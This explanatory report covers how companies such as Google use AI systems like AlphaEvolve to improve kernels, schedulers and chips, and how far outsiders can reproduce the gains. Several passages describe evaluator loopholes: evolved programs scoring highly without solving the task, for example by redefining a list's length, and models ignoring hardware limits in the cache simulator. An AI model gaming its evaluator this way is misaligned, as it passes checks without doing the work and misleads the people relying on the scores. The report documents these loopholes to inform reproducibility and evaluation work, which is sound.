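# AI systems that improve AI development inside companies, and how far their gains depend on private infrastructure

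## Kernels, schedulers, evaluators and what reproducing a gain means

Companies that develop large AI models now use those models to help build the next ones. The models write and debug code, tune the low-level programs that run on AI chips, filter training data and set up experiments. People in the field call this the automation of AI research and development (AI R&D), which covers everything from an engineer using a coding assistant to a system that searches for better software on its own for days. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published accounts of their gains. Most of those gains were made inside the companies, where the models had private code to work on, records of what the company's machines were running, and a great deal of hardware. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell how much of a gain came from the model and how much from these resources. The difference matters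 to anyone who wants to repeat or check the work, including AI safety researchers, who usually have far less computing power.

### AI in the research process at leading companies

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on the subject with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and divides AI R&D roughly by job title. Research scientists think up hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which projects get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, keep it from crashing, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and build datasets.

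In mid-2025 AI helped mostly with the engineers' share of the work, above all coding. One machine learning researcher at the workshop reported that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken hours by hand. An employee of a leading company was using internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments (scored practice tasks) for training future models. Companies also had models grade other models' output on a massive scale, for instance to filter training data. Staff often used new models for their own research before their public release.

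These are anecdotes, and models have improved a great deal since. Toner and colleagues also point to a study in which AI tools slowed some developers down. They explain that better evidence is scarce because outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Companies have little incentive to collect the numbers, may consider them commercially sensitive, and may prefer to publish the ones that attract investors.

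### What training a large model involves

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, a little at a time until the model predicts text well. Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large tables of numbers together. Developers run it on accelerators, chips built for AI computation such as NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The largest jobs use tens of thousands of these chips at once.

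A kernel is a small program that carries out one heavy operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. *Kernel Foundry* (2026), which describes a system for optimising kernels, explains that many threads run a kernel in parallel, and that the kernel determines how the computation and its memory traffic map onto the hardware. Two kernels can give the same answer at very different speeds, because a chip may spend most of its time waiting for data. In *How to Scale Your Model*, Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chip rated at 500 trillion operations a second that manages a tenth of that while it moves parameters around in memory. They also argue that promising designs routinely fail because they cannot run efficiently at scale, or because nobody does the work to make them efficient.

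The cluster scheduler, one level up, is the software that decides which machine in a data centre runs which job. Google's is called Borg. A scheduler that places jobs badly wastes capacity. For example, a machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if half its processors are idle. Engineers call those idle processors stranded resources.

Training code feeds in the data, divides the model among the chips and saves progress in case something breaks. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), by Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models, compares several public versions, which range from about 9,000 to 269,000 lines of code. A large AI developer normally has an internal codebase, which includes its private training code and the tools, tests and history that have built up around it.

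Developers run experiments before the main training run. Hugging Face reports the full compute used for SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The main run took 384 GPUs for 30 days, or 276,480 GPU-hours. Debugging, a restart and more than 100 ablations, which are short trial runs that each change one thing, took another 161,280 GPU-hours. Reasoning alone could not have replaced the ablations. For example, training on scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they look like ideal training text.

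The main run seems to be an even smaller part of the total at companies nearer the frontier. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for R&D in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. They put the share at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, but final runs account for a minority of spending in all three. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Research compute, the computing power used for experiments, is therefore a large target for savings, and an AI system that picks better experiments could matter more than one that speeds up the final run.

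### What one percent is worth

Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on computing, and one kernel accounts for 5% of the running time on its machines. An AI system finds a version that runs 1.25 times as fast. This cuts the kernel's running time by a fifth and the total by 1%, saving the company $20 million a year. If the search cost $500,000 in computing and salaries, the company would recover that in about nine days. A university lab that spends $200,000 a year on the same kind of work would save only $2,000 a year with the same kernel, so it would need 250 years to recover the cost of the search.

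Real budgets are larger than the invented budget. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. One percent of that is about $100 million, though any single kernel affects only part of that spending.

The arithmetic in the example is a form of Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967. If an operation takes up a share *s* of the running time and a new kernel makes it *σ* times as fast, the total running time falls by

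*s* × (1 − 1/*σ*),

and the savings from several operations add up. A headline speedup gives only *σ*. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, went and measured *s*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 write kernels for 56 standard test problems and confirmed a speedup on 22 of them, with a median of 1.235. On an operation that takes 3% of the running time, such a kernel saves about 0.6%. On one that takes 40%, it saves about 7.6%.

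The researchers then profiled seven real workloads and measured how much of the running time new kernels could plausibly improve. The share ranged from 8.9% for a language model with 70 billion parameters answering prompts to 58.2% for a recommender, the kind of model that ranks posts and adverts. It was low for large language models because they spend most of their time in matrix multiplication and attention kernels that specialists have spent years tuning. The realistic overall saving was roughly 1% for language models and 8.6% for the recommender.

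Those estimates come from one type of GPU and are based on the assumption that nobody will beat the specialists' kernels. That assumption is probably more likely to hold for a popular NVIDIA chip than for a company's own new chip, which far fewer people have worked on.

### What a program can score

An evaluator is a program that checks and scores a candidate solution. For a kernel, it can simply run the candidate on test inputs, compare the output with that of a trusted version, and time it, which often takes seconds. A language model can then propose thousands of variants while the evaluator discards the broken and slow ones, and the best of the rest become starting points for the next round. This loop is called evolutionary search, and Google's AlphaEvolve uses it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaEvolve* that tasks requiring experiments by hand are out of scope.

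It is less clear how much expertise a language model itself brings to the loop. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a survey, says that these models capture expert knowledge about kernels that is hard to write down as rules. *Kernel Foundry* is more skeptical, arguing that general training data contains little about the hardware details that make a kernel fast. If that is right, the model has to get much of this missing knowledge from the evaluator and its timings.

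A research idea, such as a new mixture of training data, is harder to evaluate. Hugging Face's standard small test trains a model of 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens (word pieces), which takes about a day and a half on eight GPUs. The result is a set of benchmark scores for a small model, which may not carry over to a big one. In the team's experience, a change that hurts in a small run is safe to discard, but one that helps needs a longer test before anybody should believe it. Even then, no score can settle whether the idea was worth the GPU time or whether a surprising result is a bug. Toner and colleagues call work "messy" if it has vague specifications, requires a lot of context, involves other people or lacks a clear measure of success. Evaluations include very little messy work because clean tasks are easier to specify and grade. At the start of 2026, they knew of no benchmark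 for proposing experiments or setting a research direction.

Even with kernels, an evaluator can accept wrong answers. KernelBench, a widely used public benchmark, accepted any output within a fixed distance of the correct one. On four of the 60 problems that Agarwal and colleagues examined, the correct numbers were so small that an answer of all zeros would pass. One kernel in their own results scored as 283 times faster than the standard version but had written only 0.3% of its output. They investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible. Another wrong kernel had a more believable score of 1.741, and for two days they thought it was their best result.

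An evaluator can also work correctly but measure the wrong thing. Public benchmarks mostly use synthetic inputs, a single GPU and simplified interfaces, while a company's production workload consists of the jobs, data shapes and traffic its systems actually handle. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels with good benchmark scores routinely perform worse once engineers put them into the serving software that runs a model for its users. A company can avoid much of this problem by testing on records of its own traffic.

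### What a reported gain may rest on

Behind any gain that a company reports there may be some or all of the following:

- the model, possibly a version that the public cannot use yet
- an evaluator that is fast enough to run many times and hard to fool
- workload records, from which engineers can build realistic tests
- the internal codebase
- hardware, which may be a chip that only one company has
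- compute, both to run the model and to score its proposals
- expert staff, who choose the problem, write the evaluator and judge what comes out
- permission to change a live system

Experts could still improve on the work of strong coding agents in the summer of 2026. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from the Chinese company Baidu entered a public kernel-writing contest. The team compared kernels from agents working alone with kernels from agents helped by specialists, who suggested what to optimise and supplied good reference code and information about the workload. The kernels made with help were faster for every operation compared. Toner and colleagues note that staff at AI companies have a further advantage because they know their own models well enough to give them suitable tasks.

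An outsider with enough money can rent GPUs, pay for a public model and hire engineers, but generally can't buy workload records, an internal codebase or permission to change a live system. This lack of access affects testing as well as the work itself. A realistic test of an AI researcher would need training code, datasets and records of past experiments. Toner and colleagues observe that such material is either private or already public, and that the model may have seen the public material in training.

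### Method, result and gain

"Can outsiders reproduce this?" could refer to the method, the result or the gain. Reproducing the method means building a search system or an agent that works the same way. Reusing the result means using the published program or design elsewhere. Reproducing the gain means obtaining the reported improvement again, on the same system or a comparable one.

AlphaEvolve's rule for placing jobs in Google's data centres is easier to reuse than its gain is to reproduce. Novikov and colleagues print the rule, which is a few lines of code, so anybody who runs a cluster can use it. A competent programmer with access to a public model can also build a similar search loop, at least in outline. But Google tailored the rule to its own workloads and capacity, and measured the improvement on its own machines. On a university cluster with a different mix of jobs, the same rule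 might help less or make things worse. An outsider could simulate it on the Borg workload records that Google released for research in 2011 and 2020, but that would test it on old jobs, not on the fleet where Google measured its gain.

The reverse also happens, when a company describes its search system in enough detail for others to rebuild it but does not release the kernels the system found.

A claimed gain can be easier to check than to reproduce. Agarwal and colleagues published all 879 of their evaluations along with the program that verified them, so anyone with the same type of GPU can rerun and time any kernel without repeating the search. To check a saving across a company's whole fleet, an outsider would need the company's own measurements from before and after the change.

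## AlphaEvolve inside Google: data-centre scheduling, Gemini kernels and chip circuits

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. It runs an evolutionary search in which Gemini, Google's family of language models, rewrites programs. An earlier DeepMind system, FunSearch, could evolve one function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Because it needs fewer samples, it can take much longer to test each one. FunSearch's tests had to finish within 20 minutes on a single processor, while AlphaEvolve's can run for hours on many accelerators. That is probably part of why Google could use it on its own data centres and chips, where a realistic test takes time.

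### How the loop works

A person starts each run by writing a program that already works, however badly, and marking the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The same person writes the evaluator, which may return several scores, and can add background such as equations, research papers or advice. The system then repeats five steps:

1. The prompt sampler picks a parent program from a database, along with a few other good programs, and puts their code and scores into a prompt with the task and the background.
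2. A Gemini model reads the prompt and proposes an edit, in the form of passages to find and text to replace them with.
3. The system applies the edit to the parent, which produces a new program.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The program and its scores go into the database.

In 2025 AlphaEvolve got its edits from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could propose many quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was slower but proposed better ones. AlphaEvolve also varies the wording of its prompts at random. It keeps a separate database of instructions that the language model wrote for itself, and these evolve alongside the programs.

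The evaluator can work in stages, running slow tests only on candidates that pass quick ones. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. For 2,000 candidates that would be 200,000 hours, or $400,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour for a rented accelerator. The quick tests would reduce this cost by removing many candidates early, but a search with a slow evaluator can still be expensive.

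The database has to preserve variety, because a search that always builds on the current best program tends to get stuck. AlphaEvolve borrows from two older techniques to do this. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, for example the best short program and the best long one. Island models keep several populations apart and let them exchange programs occasionally. Novikov and colleagues do not explain in detail how they combined the two, so anyone who rebuilds AlphaEvolve has to work that out themselves.

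The loop itself is no longer hard to get, because outsiders have built open versions and Google has offered AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers since July 2026, as Beyer announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (2026).

### Ablations on mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of the system matter by removing them one at a time on two mathematical problems. The first is to find a way to multiply two small matrices with as few multiplications of single numbers as possible. The second, the kissing number problem, is to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball without overlapping, in a given number of dimensions.

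On the matrix problem they compared the full system with five weaker versions:

- one that gave the model the same starting program every time, so that nothing evolved
- one without background in the prompt
- one that did not evolve its own instructions
- one that could change a single function but not the rest of the file
- one that used only a small language model

On the kissing number problem, the researchers tested only the versions without evolution and without background. The full system did best on both problems, averaged over three runs per setting, and removing each part they tested made the results significantly worse.

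*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports later tests, mostly on one inequality from mathematical analysis. Searches with 20 parallel threads beat the best published result much sooner than searches with two, but used more language model calls in total. A cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but its output cost about a thirtieth as much, so using it was still less expensive overall. Beating the published result cost only a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. Runs with only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included a cheap one, perhaps because the cheap model adds variety.

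Anyone can write an evaluator for a mathematical problem from its definition. Google has not published ablations of this kind for the scheduler, the Gemini kernel or the TPU circuit. The existing ablations support the claim that both the model and the loop matter, but outsiders can't tell from them how much the results inside Google owed to its own data and test systems.

### Placing jobs on Borg

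To avoid stranding resources, Borg has to match jobs that need different amounts of processing and memory with machines that have different amounts left. Novikov and colleagues treated this as a two-dimensional packing problem. Borg first finds the machines that can run a job. A short function then scores each one, and Borg picks the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. AlphaEvolve rewrote only this function, so a bad candidate could have wasted capacity but could not have sent a job to a machine unable to run it.

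The search started from the function Google was already using. The team scored each candidate in a simulator of Google's data centres, using past snapshots of real jobs and machines. They then tested the best candidate on recent snapshots that were not used in the search. It beat the existing function there too, and Google deployed it across the whole fleet.

Let *c* be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take up, and *m* the fraction of its free memory. The new function gives the machine a score of

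−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The two ratios add up to 2 when *c* and *m* are equal, and to more when they differ, so a lopsided fit lowers the score. The sum *c* + *m* is small when the machine has a lot of room. Suppose that a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and that Borg can choose between two machines:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | *c* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
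| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.00 |
| B | 5 | 64 GB | 0.80 | 0.25 | −4.56 |

Borg would put the job on machine A, leaving 4 cores and 16 GB of memory, exactly enough for another job of the same kind. Putting it on machine B would leave one core and 48 GB, with most of that memory unusable until a job arrived that needed a lot of memory and very little processing.

Among machines where a job would take equal shares of the free cores and free memory, the function also favours the emptier one. For example, a machine with 16 free cores and 64 GB of free memory would score −2.5 and beat machine A. A common textbook rule, best fit, does the opposite. It picks the fullest machine that still has room, which keeps other machines free for large jobs. Novikov and colleagues do not explain why spreading jobs out works better at Google. It may depend on the mix of jobs there, and it could backfire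 on a cluster that often receives very large jobs.

Measurements after the rollout matched the simulator's results. On average, the function recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The function had been in use for over a year when Novikov and colleagues announced AlphaEvolve. Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network for the task by trial and error. Google chose the evolved function because it performed better and because engineers could read it, debug it and predict its behaviour.

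The scheduling result is probably Google's most convincing, since the company measured it on live machines over a long period. It needed the simulator, the snapshots of Google's workloads and permission to change a scheduler that everything else at Google depends on. It also needed people, and the white paper's acknowledgements list five who co-led the scheduling work and three more who made significant contributions.

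Google has not explained how it measured the 0.7% after the rollout, or how uncertain that figure is. It has also not published the simulator, the snapshots or the old scoring function. The old function matters because the 0.7% is the gain over it. If the old function was mediocre, a modest improvement would have been enough to produce that gain. Google had presumably tuned the old function for years, but nobody outside the company can check.

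### The Gemini training kernel

Google's engineers write custom kernels for Gemini in Pallas, an extension of the company's public JAX software. One important kernel multiplies matrices that are too big for the fast memory next to the chip's arithmetic units. The kernel cuts the matrices into blocks called tiles, loads a few at a time, multiplies them and adds up the results.

The size of the tiles makes a large difference. Suppose a kernel multiplies two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices and computes the result in square tiles. With 128 by 128 tiles, it has to load each input number 64 times, and with 512 by 512 tiles, only 16 times. But tiles that are too large don't fit in the fast memory. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip, the compiler and any other operations in the kernel.

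Engineers could choose a tile size by having a program try many of them, but this interrupts research and must be repeated whenever the shapes change. They could also write a rule that works out a good tile size for any shape, which is hard and slow. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve improve the rule. They automatically collected shapes from real use of the kernel and gave half of them to the search. The evaluator timed each candidate rule on real TPUs. The team used the other half to test whether the winning rule worked on shapes it had not been tuned for. Tile size does not change the mathematical operation, so they did not have to worry much about wrong answers.

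The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one Google's experts had designed, and Google uses the new rule in production. Novikov and colleagues report that it cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

The two figures together reveal roughly how much of the training time the kernel takes up, which Google did not publish. By Amdahl's law, the saving is the kernel's share of the time, *s*, multiplied by (1 − 1/*σ*). If "23% faster" means that *σ* is 1.23, the kernel's own running time fell by 18.7%, and

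*s* = 0.01 / 0.187 ≈ 5.3%.

If it means that the running time fell by 23%, then

*s* = 0.01 / 0.23 ≈ 4.3%.

The kernel probably took about 4 to 5% of the training time, but this estimate is rough. The 1% saving is presumably rounded, and if the true figure was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share could be from about 2% to 8%. The 23% speedup may also be a plain average over shapes, while the training time depends mostly on the shapes that come up most often or take the longest. And if the chips spend part of the kernel's running time waiting for data from other chips, a faster kernel saves less than the formula predicts.

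Still, by this estimate, even a kernel that took no time at all would have shortened the training by only about 5%. The 1% saving that Google reports is close to the overall saving that Agarwal and colleagues considered realistic for language models, although they worked with different hardware.

Novikov and colleagues add that AlphaEvolve reduced the engineering work to days of automated experiments. They write in the white paper that such work used to take several months, but in their announcement that it took weeks. They give no record of hours for either figure, so it is hard to know how much expert time Google saved.

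An outsider can rent TPUs and use Pallas, and could run a similar search on their own kernel. They could not repeat Google's search, because Google has not released the kernel, the old and new rules or the collected shapes, and has not identified the version of Gemini whose training time fell. The shapes are probably the easiest part to replace, because anyone who trains a large model can log the shapes their own code produces.

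Novikov and colleagues note that Gemini was in effect speeding up its own training here. They describe the gains so far as moderate and say that each cycle of improvement takes months.

### The attention kernel and the TPU circuit

Attention is the operation a language model uses to relate each piece of a text to the others. Most developers use a fast version called FlashAttention. Google's compiler, XLA, translates FlashAttention code into a series of lower-level forms, which engineers inspect when debugging but don't normally edit. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit this compiled code directly for one important model that Google serves to users on GPUs.

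The attention kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. The announcement gives the kernel speedup as "up to 32.5%", which sounds like the best of several results, but the white paper describes a single configuration.

Errors were a greater risk here than with the tile sizes because AlphaEvolve was changing the calculation itself. During the search, the evaluator compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The work also depended on staff who knew the compiler well, and the acknowledgements thank six people for help with it. Google did not name the model or the type of GPU, or release the edited code. It also did not report whether the faster version went into use or what share of serving time the kernel accounts for,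 which is needed to work out the overall saving from the 32%.

Engineers describe chip circuits in Verilog, a hardware language, and other software translates the description into a physical layout. (AlphaChip, a different Google system, works on the layout.) AlphaEvolve's task was to reduce the area and power use of an arithmetic circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices, starting from the circuit's Verilog code. It found a simple change that removed some unnecessary bits. Google's TPU designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming TPU.

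However, the design tools that process the Verilog at a later stage had independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it is still useful to find such improvements early in the design. They give no figure for the area or power saved. According to the acknowledgements, one person provided the system for evaluating circuits and four people verified and validated the results, which is a lot of expert attention for one small change. An outsider would need the TPU's source design to begin similar work.

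### What Google added in 2026

In May 2026 Novikov and colleagues published an update with further results from inside Google. It contains headline figures but hardly any methods. Technical papers from earlier that year seem to supply the missing details for some of the figures.

No such paper exists for Spanner, Google's large distributed database. Spanner first writes new data to fresh files and later merges those files in the background, so it writes the same data to disk several times. The ratio of data written to data originally sent is called "write amplification". AlphaEvolve improved the rules for what to merge and when, which cut write amplification by 20%. Google did not publish the old or new rules, the test workload or the actual ratio. Spanner is a general-purpose database, so any benefit to AI development is indirect.

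Google also now uses AlphaEvolve regularly to design TPUs, according to the update. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describes a circuit so counterintuitive and efficient that Google built it into its next generation of chips. The update again gives no figures for speed, area or power, and it is unclear whether the circuit is new or the one from the 2025 white paper, which was also going into an upcoming TPU.

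#### Smaller programs

According to the update, AlphaEvolve contributed to compiler techniques that reduced the storage software takes up by nearly 9%. This seems to refer to *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026). A compiler turns source code into a program that a machine can run, and it decides when to replace a call to a function with a copy of the function. Copying often makes a program bigger, but if the program calls the function in only one place, the compiler can copy it there and delete the original, which makes the program smaller.

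Chen and colleagues evolved a new rule for this decision in Google's internal version of LLVM, a public compiler. The evaluator compiled one of Google's internal search applications and measured the size of the result. After a day and a half, the new rule produced a program 5.23% smaller than LLVM's standard rule did. The team then tried the rule on more than ten other programs that Google uses in production, and it reduced their size by an average of 8.79%.

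That is presumably the "nearly 9%". But the neural network Google already used for the same decision achieved 8.52% on the same programs, so the evolved rule made them only about 0.3% smaller than before. Its main advantage may be that its 143 lines of readable code are easier to maintain than a neural network inside a compiler. The team printed the code in full, so outsiders can reuse it, but they can't use the internal programs on which Google tested it.

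Making programs faster was harder than making them smaller. Starting from a rule that never copied anything, a search with Gemini 2.5 Pro stalled at a rule that produced programs 2.4% slower than LLVM's standard rule did. After 100 rounds, which took about a week, the newer Gemini 3 Pro had only matched the standard rule. It beat that rule only after the team gave it the older model's best rule as a starting point.

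#### Cache policies in two days

According to the update, AlphaEvolve found better cache replacement policies in two days, a task that would have taken people months. A cache is a small, fast memory inside a processor, and its replacement policy determines which data to remove when it is full. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes the same comparison in almost the same words, so the update very likely refers to that work.

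Unlike the Borg result, theirs comes entirely from simulation. They connected AlphaEvolve to ChampSim, a public processor simulator, and ran it on recordings of workloads that Google has released publicly. The new policy made the simulated processor 8.2% faster than a simple standard policy did, compared with 2.9% for the best earlier policy. To save time, they tested the final policy on only 75 million instructions per workload, which a real processor would run in well under a second. A cache policy is part of a chip's hardware, so the new one cannot save Google anything until the company builds a chip that uses it.

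Outsiders have a better chance of repeating this result than of repeating any from 2025, because the simulator and the recordings are both public, but they would need a lot of computing power. In the longer tests that Gupta and colleagues ran on a different set of programs, one simulation could take more than 12 hours, and simulations of several processor cores often took two to four days. Maintenance sometimes interrupted a simulation, which then had to restart from the beginning. The team eventually built a dedicated cluster for the long runs.

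They also had to check the policies by hand. The language models sometimes ignored the limits on how much hardware a policy could use, and the simulator did not measure hardware use. In an early run, one policy seemed to beat the best human design by 3 to 4%, but it did so by skipping a step that the simulator cannot skip correctly. ChampSim had a check for this, but the compiler removes such checks when it builds the fast version of the simulator, which the team needed.

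#### A rule that worked everywhere except on Search

*AI-PROPELLER* (Mamatha Ananda, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing how much private workloads matter. The team worked on code layout, the order in which the pieces of a program sit in memory. A processor runs a program faster when the pieces it uses together are stored near each other. Google already had software that rearranges the pieces within each function, and the team used AlphaEvolve to find a rule for rearranging them across functions.

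They ran the search on part of Clang, a public compiler, and it took 2.7 days. To detect improvements that could be well below 1%, they locked the processors at a fixed frequency and ran every candidate ten times. The rule they found made Clang 1.6% faster and also worked well on two other public programs, LevelDB and Redis, but it made no difference on Google Search.

The team then retuned the rule on Search's own test workload, which changed three numbers, including a threshold that fell from 213 to 53. The new version made Search 0.23% faster than the layout method Google was using in production. That may be worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it is a seventh of the gain on Clang.

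So the search on a public program produced a rule whose basic logic was good enough for Google Search. Ordinary tuning software then used the private workload to choose the right settings, without needing a language model. If this pattern is typical, outsiders could adapt a published rule to their own systems with fairly little effort, as long as they have a realistic workload and a machine running little else to test on. But this is only one case, and it is hard to tell why the gain on Search was so much smaller, because Google withheld some of the measurements as proprietary.

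### How much work it takes to state a problem

Before AlphaEvolve can start, someone has to turn the problem into a starting program and an evaluator. Novikov and colleagues do not report how long this took for Borg, the kernels or the TPU circuit. The best evidence on this setup work comes from mathematicians.

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians from US and European universities who used AlphaEvolve for three months. They had plenty of help. Google had spent nine months developing an interface with its own experts, and about 150 people inside the company were using it every month. Each participant got a 45-minute introduction and could ask the AlphaEvolve team for advice in a shared chat. An AI assistant, with instructions based on the team's experience, drafted the starting program and the evaluator.

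Even so, the participants set up more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each. They rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. Typically, they started several short runs, looked at what went wrong and changed the setup before committing to a run of several days.

One reason is that a clear mathematical question may not be in a form that suits AlphaEvolve. For the kissing number problem, Google's experts found that asking for a program that searches for an arrangement of balls within a time limit works better than the more obvious approach of asking for a program that outputs one. It also helps to let each new program start from the best arrangement so far. The experts took many months to learn techniques like these.

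Scores can also be too coarse. One participant wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few planes as possible, and the score was the number of planes. AlphaEvolve quickly reached an easy solution and then got stuck, because the score didn't show whether a new attempt was closer to using one plane fewer. A team member suggested allowing solutions that miss a few edges, with a large penalty for each missed edge, to guide the search.

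Some programs get a high score without solving the problem. In one experiment, a program defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant. Bäuerle and colleagues added an AI critic that looks for known loopholes before a run begins. It caught many, but others turned up during the runs, and participants reported that closing those took a lot of effort.

Georgiev and colleagues give a more favourable account. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and usually needed no more than a few hours to set one up. But one of them, Adam Zsolt Wagner, had helped to build AlphaEvolve, and they say they got better at prompting it with practice. They also found that experts in a problem's subject always got much better results than other users. Sometimes a small hint was enough. In one case AlphaEvolve kept finding constructions well short of the best known. When they ran it again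 and told it only how good a construction was possible, it eventually matched the best known size, up to minor terms.

An engineer who wants a faster kernel has a clearer goal than a mathematician exploring a conjecture, so the problems inside Google may have taken fewer attempts to set up. But the cache simulator case suggests that loopholes are a problem in engineering too. The participants in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues also had no strict limits on computing and did not pay for their runs, whereas a university group with a fixed budget could not afford 200 rounds of trial and error.

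## Outside versions of AlphaEvolve and Google's paid service

Google has not released AlphaEvolve's code, but its white paper describes the loop in enough detail that several groups rebuilt it within months. Their systems are free to download, and people have tried them on scheduling and on the mathematical problems AlphaEvolve worked on.

### Four open systems

OpenEvolve, which Asankhaya Sharma published in 2025, is the closest copy of AlphaEvolve. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Barbarians at the Gate* that OpenEvolve left out some of AlphaEvolve's features, such as instructions that evolve alongside the programs. Researchers have run OpenEvolve on OpenAI's and Google's models and on small open models.

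The Japanese company Sakana AI built ShinkaEvolve to work with fewer candidate programs. According to *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), the system keeps AlphaEvolve's separate populations and find-and-replace edits. It also rejects new programs that are nearly identical to existing ones before testing them, and learns during the run which of several models makes the most useful edits. The models are mostly closed ones from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

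CodeEvolve comes from the Brazilian financial company Inter and two universities. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (*CODEEVOLVE*, 2025) kept the evolving instructions and added a step that shows the model a program's earlier versions, so that it can continue a line of improvement. They ran the system on Google's Gemini 2.5 models and on Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters.

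*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) builds on OpenEvolve but replaces the group of large models with one open model of 8 billion parameters. It can also use reinforcement learning during the search to train the model to propose better edits. Its database holds up to 10,000 programs, compared with 70 in OpenEvolve's usual setup.

A small model needs many more attempts than a large one. On one packing problem, ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's result within 150 programs. ThetaEvolve, which uses a small model, generates 512 programs per step, or about 33,000 in a 65-step run. Testing that many programs is practical only if each test is quick.

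This limit affected ShinkaEvolve's search for a better rule for training models made of many small "experts" to use those experts evenly. Testing each candidate meant training a model with 556 million parameters, so the search stopped after 30 candidates. The best rule still did better than a widely used one when a model about five times as large was trained with it.

### Scores on AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems

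The packing problem is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. According to Wang and colleagues, the best human result was 2.634 and AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586. ShinkaEvolve, ThetaEvolve and CodeEvolve have all since reached about 2.63598.

Assumpção and colleagues compared CodeEvolve with AlphaEvolve's published results on nine problems. CodeEvolve won on four, each by less than 0.06%, and tied on one. It fell short by 0.2% and 1.5% on two hexagon-packing problems, and by 0.7% and 8% on two inequalities. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve on all five of the other problems with Gemini 2.5, and on three of them with the open Qwen model. But overtaking AlphaEvolve on the 26-circle problem took only about $6 of model calls with Qwen, compared with about $35 with Gemini.

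The researchers could not run AlphaEvolve, so they took its scores from Google's publications and had no control over how many candidates it tested or how long it ran. Gemini 2.5 is also newer than the models behind AlphaEvolve's original results. The nine problems leave out matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, the two that Google used for its ablations.

The CodeEvolve paper did match the conditions when it compared CodeEvolve with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. All three systems used the Qwen model with the same budget, over three runs per problem. CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of the nine problems, OpenEvolve on two and ShinkaEvolve on one. This test is fairer, but it compares the open systems only with each other, not with AlphaEvolve. It may also have put ShinkaEvolve at a disadvantage, because ShinkaEvolve learns which model to use, and that doesn't help when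 there is only one.

One of ThetaEvolve's two records depended on Google's work. The task was to lower a bound in an inequality. Starting from a program that Google had published, ThetaEvolve reached 1.5068, which beat the best human result of 1.5097 but not AlphaEvolve's 1.5032. It got slightly below AlphaEvolve's figure only after Wang and colleagues started it from AlphaEvolve's best solution, which Google had also published.

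This work was possible because the evaluators are public or easy to write, but small differences between evaluators made results harder to compare. OpenEvolve's evaluator lets circles overlap by a millionth and AlphaEvolve's doesn't, so Wang and colleagues had to show that their record still held after they shrank the circles slightly. They also corrected typos in Google's evaluator for another inequality, so their scores on it can't be compared with Google's.

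### Scheduling and caching with public simulators

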